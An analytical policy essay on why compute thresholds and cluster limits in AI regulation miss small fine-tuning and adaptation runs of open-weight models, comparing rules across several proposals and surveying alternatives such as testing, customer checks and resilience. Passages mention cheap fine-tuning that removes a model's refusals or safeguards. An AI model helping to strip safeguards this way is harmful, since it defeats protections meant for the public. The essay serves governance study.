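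A release gives everyone a capability immediately, but even without one, the capability gets easier to reach over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the MIRI draft, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only 16 in about eight years.

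### Four adaptation runs under four kinds of rule

The table shows which rules would cover four adaptation runs of increasing size. The network column uses the 100 Gbit/s cut-off from Executive Order 14110. For cluster size, the table uses the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second and the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. For the compute of a single run, it uses Commerce's proposed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the MIRI draft's 10²³ FLOP ceiling on post-training and the EU's one-third test for modified models. For cumulative compute, it uses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶.

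| Run | Network speed | Cluster size | Compute of the run | Cumulative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on Llama 3.1 70B, 8 H100s, 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | No | No | No | No |
| s1, 16 H100s, 10¹⁹ FLOP | Only if the two nodes had a fast link | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1's RL, 512 H800s, about 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Probably | MIRI limit only | Probably, under the MIRI ceiling only | No |
| Composer 2, over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the report is correct | Probably, for the training cluster | MIRI limit; probably not the order's | MIRI ceiling and EU one-third test | Possibly the EU's, but not SB 53's |

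Almost none of the limits would cover the two small runs. s1 used exactly the maximum number of chips that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites. A rule based only on network speed might have covered s1, but it would also cover any two servers on a modern data-center network, whatever they were doing.

DeepSeek's cluster was about 200 times too slow to count under the executive order. DeepSeek also showed the weakness of limiting the speed of links between chips, because it trained one of the best-known reasoning models of 2025 on H800s despite their slower links. Scher and colleagues estimate the total training compute of DeepSeek-R1, including the base model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

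Composer 2 is the only one of these runs that might meet a test now in force. If Cursor did use more compute than went into the base model, the run easily passed the EU's one-third test. The total for the base model and the extra training would then be at least 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and could exceed 10²⁵ depending on how much more Cursor used.

The cumulative column depends heavily on the base model. Llama 3.1 405B is already above the EU's threshold, so under a simple cumulative rule every fine-tuned copy would exceed it too, even one trained for ten minutes to write in a different style. The EU's separate test for modified models avoids this, but it also exempts a ten-minute run that removes the model's refusals.

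### Compute thresholds as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the developer's data. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Training compute correlates with a model's error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They therefore want thresholds to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

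*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to the limited function they propose for thresholds. A threshold used as a filter can be crude if its consequences are mild. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case for registration duties, where the main harm from a mistake is unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

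That is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, but it does not address dangerous models below the threshold. A small adaptation of a capable open-weight model could produce such a model.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers one more reason to find ways of using less compute. Heim and Koessler answer that, with a given algorithm, less compute means a less capable model, so a developer gains little by cutting it. Their answer is convincing for a developer who trains from scratch, but much less so for one who starts from another company's weights or trains on a stronger model's outputs, because most of the capability then comes from compute that someone else used.

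Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute, for three reasons. The research linking compute to performance mostly concerns pretraining. Fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. Many people also fine-tune the same model, so measuring and testing every version would be very burdensome. Heim and Koessler still want developers to fine-tune a model when testing it for dangerous capabilities, and to repeat the tests periodically on improved versions.

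*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes fine-tuning as typically using under 1% of pretraining compute. This remains true of most small runs, but developers now do far more RL, and Cursor's reported use was over 100% of pretraining compute. The objection that oversight would be too burdensome has become stronger, since Hugging Face now hosts well over a million models.

### Counting modifications, distillation and inference

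Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They based this on evidence that fine-tuning raises a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of that compute. A developer who used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning would then have a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over the executive order's threshold. SB 53 now also adds up a developer's own training compute, but without the 15% condition.

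Hardly anyone who modifies another company's model uses enough compute to reach the 15% cut-off, so it addresses the objection about burden but leaves small runs uncovered. The 2% figure is for general performance, and much smaller runs have had larger effects on narrow tasks. For example, the fine-tuning that produced s1's large gain in mathematics took far less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute.

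Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators multiply a model's training compute by up to about ten to account for distillation and other kinds of model reuse. A student model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could then count as 2 × 10²⁶. This could extend oversight to a large company that distilled its own frontier model to stay below a threshold. But a run the size of s1 would count as only 10²⁰ FLOP, which is still 100,000 times below the EU threshold.

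Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the EU can use benchmarks and other technical evidence, as well as training compute, to find that a model has high-impact capabilities, so a distilled model below 10²⁵ FLOP can still fall under the AI Act's stricter duties. A regulator can use this power more easily on a well-known commercial model than on a privately adapted one that nobody has submitted for testing.

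California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. One H100 node would need about 300 years to do that much computation.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by increasing inference compute, the computation used to produce them. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could undermine training thresholds altogether, but notes that extra inference often stops helping at some point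 unless researchers find new ways to use it.

If the threshold included inference compute, whether a model exceeded it would depend on how people used the model. The same weights could be below the threshold when a student asks one question and above it when a company has the model work on a problem for a week. A developer who published the weights could not know in advance whether the model would exceed the threshold.

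### Duties on developers who modify models

Governments could regulate the people who modify models instead of adjusting the calculations used for oversight. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by building software around it. Such a developer can increase risk on purpose, by removing safeguards, or by accident, when a legitimate improvement also makes the model better at something harmful.

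A government could require some downstream developers to test modified models for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. Williams and colleagues see practical problems with this. Downstream developers are numerous, ranging from individuals to large corporations, and rules can burden the smallest most. Developers may also know too little about the original model to judge the effects of their changes. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any such duties to developers whose changes could raise risk to an unacceptable level.

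The original developer usually has more money than those who later modify its model, and knows the model better. A government could require the developer to build in safeguards and restrict some kinds of modification. But the developer cannot foresee every change that others might make, and strict rules could lead it to block useful ones. It also cannot block changes to an open-weight model after release, so this approach works best for closed models that customers fine-tune through the developer's own service.

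Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers. They expect rules for original developers will also have to address modification, and want governments to prepare targeted duties for downstream developers in case those rules fall short. They also discuss clarifying how existing liability law applies to downstream developers. Testing and reporting duties could reduce accidents among companies that follow the law, but someone who adapts a model to commit a crime is unlikely to report it.

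### Much lower cluster limits

A government could set the cluster limit low enough to cover a cluster of just a few servers. The MIRI draft does this by setting the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues say would have cost about $500,000 to buy in 2025.

No public register of owners exists, so any estimate of how many this would affect rests on assumptions. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and 5% of them, or one million, are outside the largest technology companies in clusters above the limit. The limit would then cover about 5,000 of these owners if they have 200 each on average, or 20,000 if they have 50. Either number is hundreds of times larger than the zero to 15 companies that Commerce expected its 2024 proposal to cover, and the owners would probably include many universities, hospitals and medium-sized businesses.

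These owners would give up a good deal of privacy. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to monitored chips until tamper-resistant monitoring hardware is ready. A hospital that trains models on patient records would have to let outsiders near the machines that hold those records. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that governments could misuse the monitoring, but think the risk from superintelligent AI justifies it.

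The limit would also have to keep falling. If the compute needed for a given capability drops by a factor of three each year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and say it would be morally undesirable to try. They propose restricting research on better training methods so that the compute needed stops falling. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how countries could check that others follow such restrictions.

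Even if every cluster above the limit were monitored, the MIRI draft would allow small runs. It requires no approval for training below 10²² FLOP, and the 100-million-token LoRA run on Llama 3.1 70B uses about 1/350 of that. Scher and colleagues designed the draft to stop new and more capable models, and they want it in place before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to use. If such a model already existed, they say, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive.

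Recent work on verification has focused on data-center chips and declared clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews ways to verify all AI accelerators above a compute threshold and leaves consumer graphics chips to further research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, which would give inspectors evidence of what its chips did. If it works, inspectors could learn much more about adaptation runs on known clusters, but they would still need another way to find undeclared servers.

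### Testing, security and checks on customers

Several other controls do not depend on finding a cluster at all. The table compares them with a lower cluster limit.

| Control | What it can find or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower cluster limit | Undeclared clusters of a few servers | Smaller machines and permitted small runs |
| Testing fine-tuned versions before release | Dangerous abilities that skilled testers can bring out | Abilities that better methods bring out later |
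| Weight security | Theft and leaks of closed models | Models that developers release on purpose |
| Checks by cloud and fine-tuning companies | Suspicious customers and some harmful jobs | Adaptation on privately owned machines |
| Training that resists modification | Some cheap attempts to add harmful knowledge or remove safeguards | Existing models and information supplied by the user |

Testing before release is the best developed of these. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss is an example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends that developers of open-weight models account for malicious fine-tuning in their tests. A developer that finds a serious problem can still keep the weights private, so one careful test can prevent many harmful adaptations. After release, a better training method or a new dataset can make the result out of date, and the developer can no longer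 withhold the weights.

A developer also has to decide how to interpret the result. One common measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many releases can together add a lot of risk even if each adds an acceptable amount. If every developer compares its model with the most capable one available, the baseline rises with each release.

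Weight security protects models before their weights are released and matters most for the strongest closed models. Some companies have promised to protect their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Research suggests that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Developers could make some improvements quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years.

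Checks on customers can cover small runs that fall below every compute threshold. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large cloud companies verify their customers' identities, watch for suspicious activity and prepare to shut down models that are causing harm. They note that a small number of these companies probably own a large share of all AI chips. With these checks, someone who rented one server for an afternoon would leave a record, even if the job looked ordinary.

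How much a company can learn about a customer's fine-tuning depends on the service it provides. A company that rents out whole servers usually sees who is paying, which chips they use and for how long, but a two-hour fine-tuning job looks much the same whether its purpose is medical or criminal. A company that runs the fine-tuning itself, as Thinking Machines Lab does with Tinker, handles the training data and has a better chance of noticing harm, because it could examine the data or test the finished model. Customers would have to accept more scrutiny of their data in return. Neither kind of check applies to someone who fine-tunes on their own hardware.

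Developers can also try to make models harder to adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing harmful examples from training data can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* found a similar advantage, except when the prompt supplied the missing information. Developers have begun to use such methods in major releases, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists their effectiveness against real attackers as an open question. These methods also don't affect capable models that people have already downloaded.

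### Preparing for wider access

If controls can only delay the spread of a capability, the delay is useful only if people use the time to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling AI development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses. They want society to reduce the harm that a given capability would cause once many people have it.

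Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During that time, governments and companies know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests using it to strengthen the computer systems of power companies and other critical services, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She stresses that these are only examples and that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

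Toner also supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, such as keeping the most advanced models private for a time. She objects to trying to stop the spread forever, because that would require more and more surveillance as the necessary hardware got smaller and cheaper.

The buffer may be short. Toner wrote in 2025 that a task that needed a world-class cluster could often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. AISI estimates the lag for hacking at only four to seven months. That is enough time for a software company to fix a flaw, but hardly enough for a country to replace the old computers in its hospitals and power stations. Toner expects trouble if AI advances very quickly, and she worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking.

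Scher and colleagues think defence will not be enough, because some AI-assisted attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and too difficult to defend against. Pilz and colleagues partly share this concern. They expect the strongest models to help defenders find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do, but note that even a very good protein model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model's help. They therefore want governments to restrict the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers.

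The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to build resilience against AI risks as uneven and largely untested, although some measures, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature. Unlike controls on training, resilience measures work regardless of where the attacker got the model. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether the attacker used a closed model, a stolen one or a copy fine-tuned at home.

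Another defense of compute oversight, which Pilz and colleagues point out, is that the amount of compute someone controls also limits how many copies of a model they can run. A person with one server may be able to adapt a dangerous model but not to run it on the scale that a large company can. Governments that oversee large collections of chips could therefore still limit the harm from mass use.

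How much this helps depends on the kind of harm. A model the size of Llama 3.1 70B needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate a token. An H100 node running at 10% of its maximum speed can therefore generate about two billion tokens in four days, enough for a million conversations of 2,000 tokens each. That could support a sizeable fraud or propaganda campaign. A thousand copies working continuously on long tasks, each generating 10 million tokens a day, would need about 20 such nodes, and more if they also had to read a lot of material. Someone seeking help with a single biological weapon would need almost no compute.

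Even for mass use, network speed would be a poor thing to monitor. Each copy of a model can run on its own server, so the servers can be in different places with ordinary internet connections. A limit on total chips or a check on customers could cover such an operation, but a rule based on fast links between machines might not.
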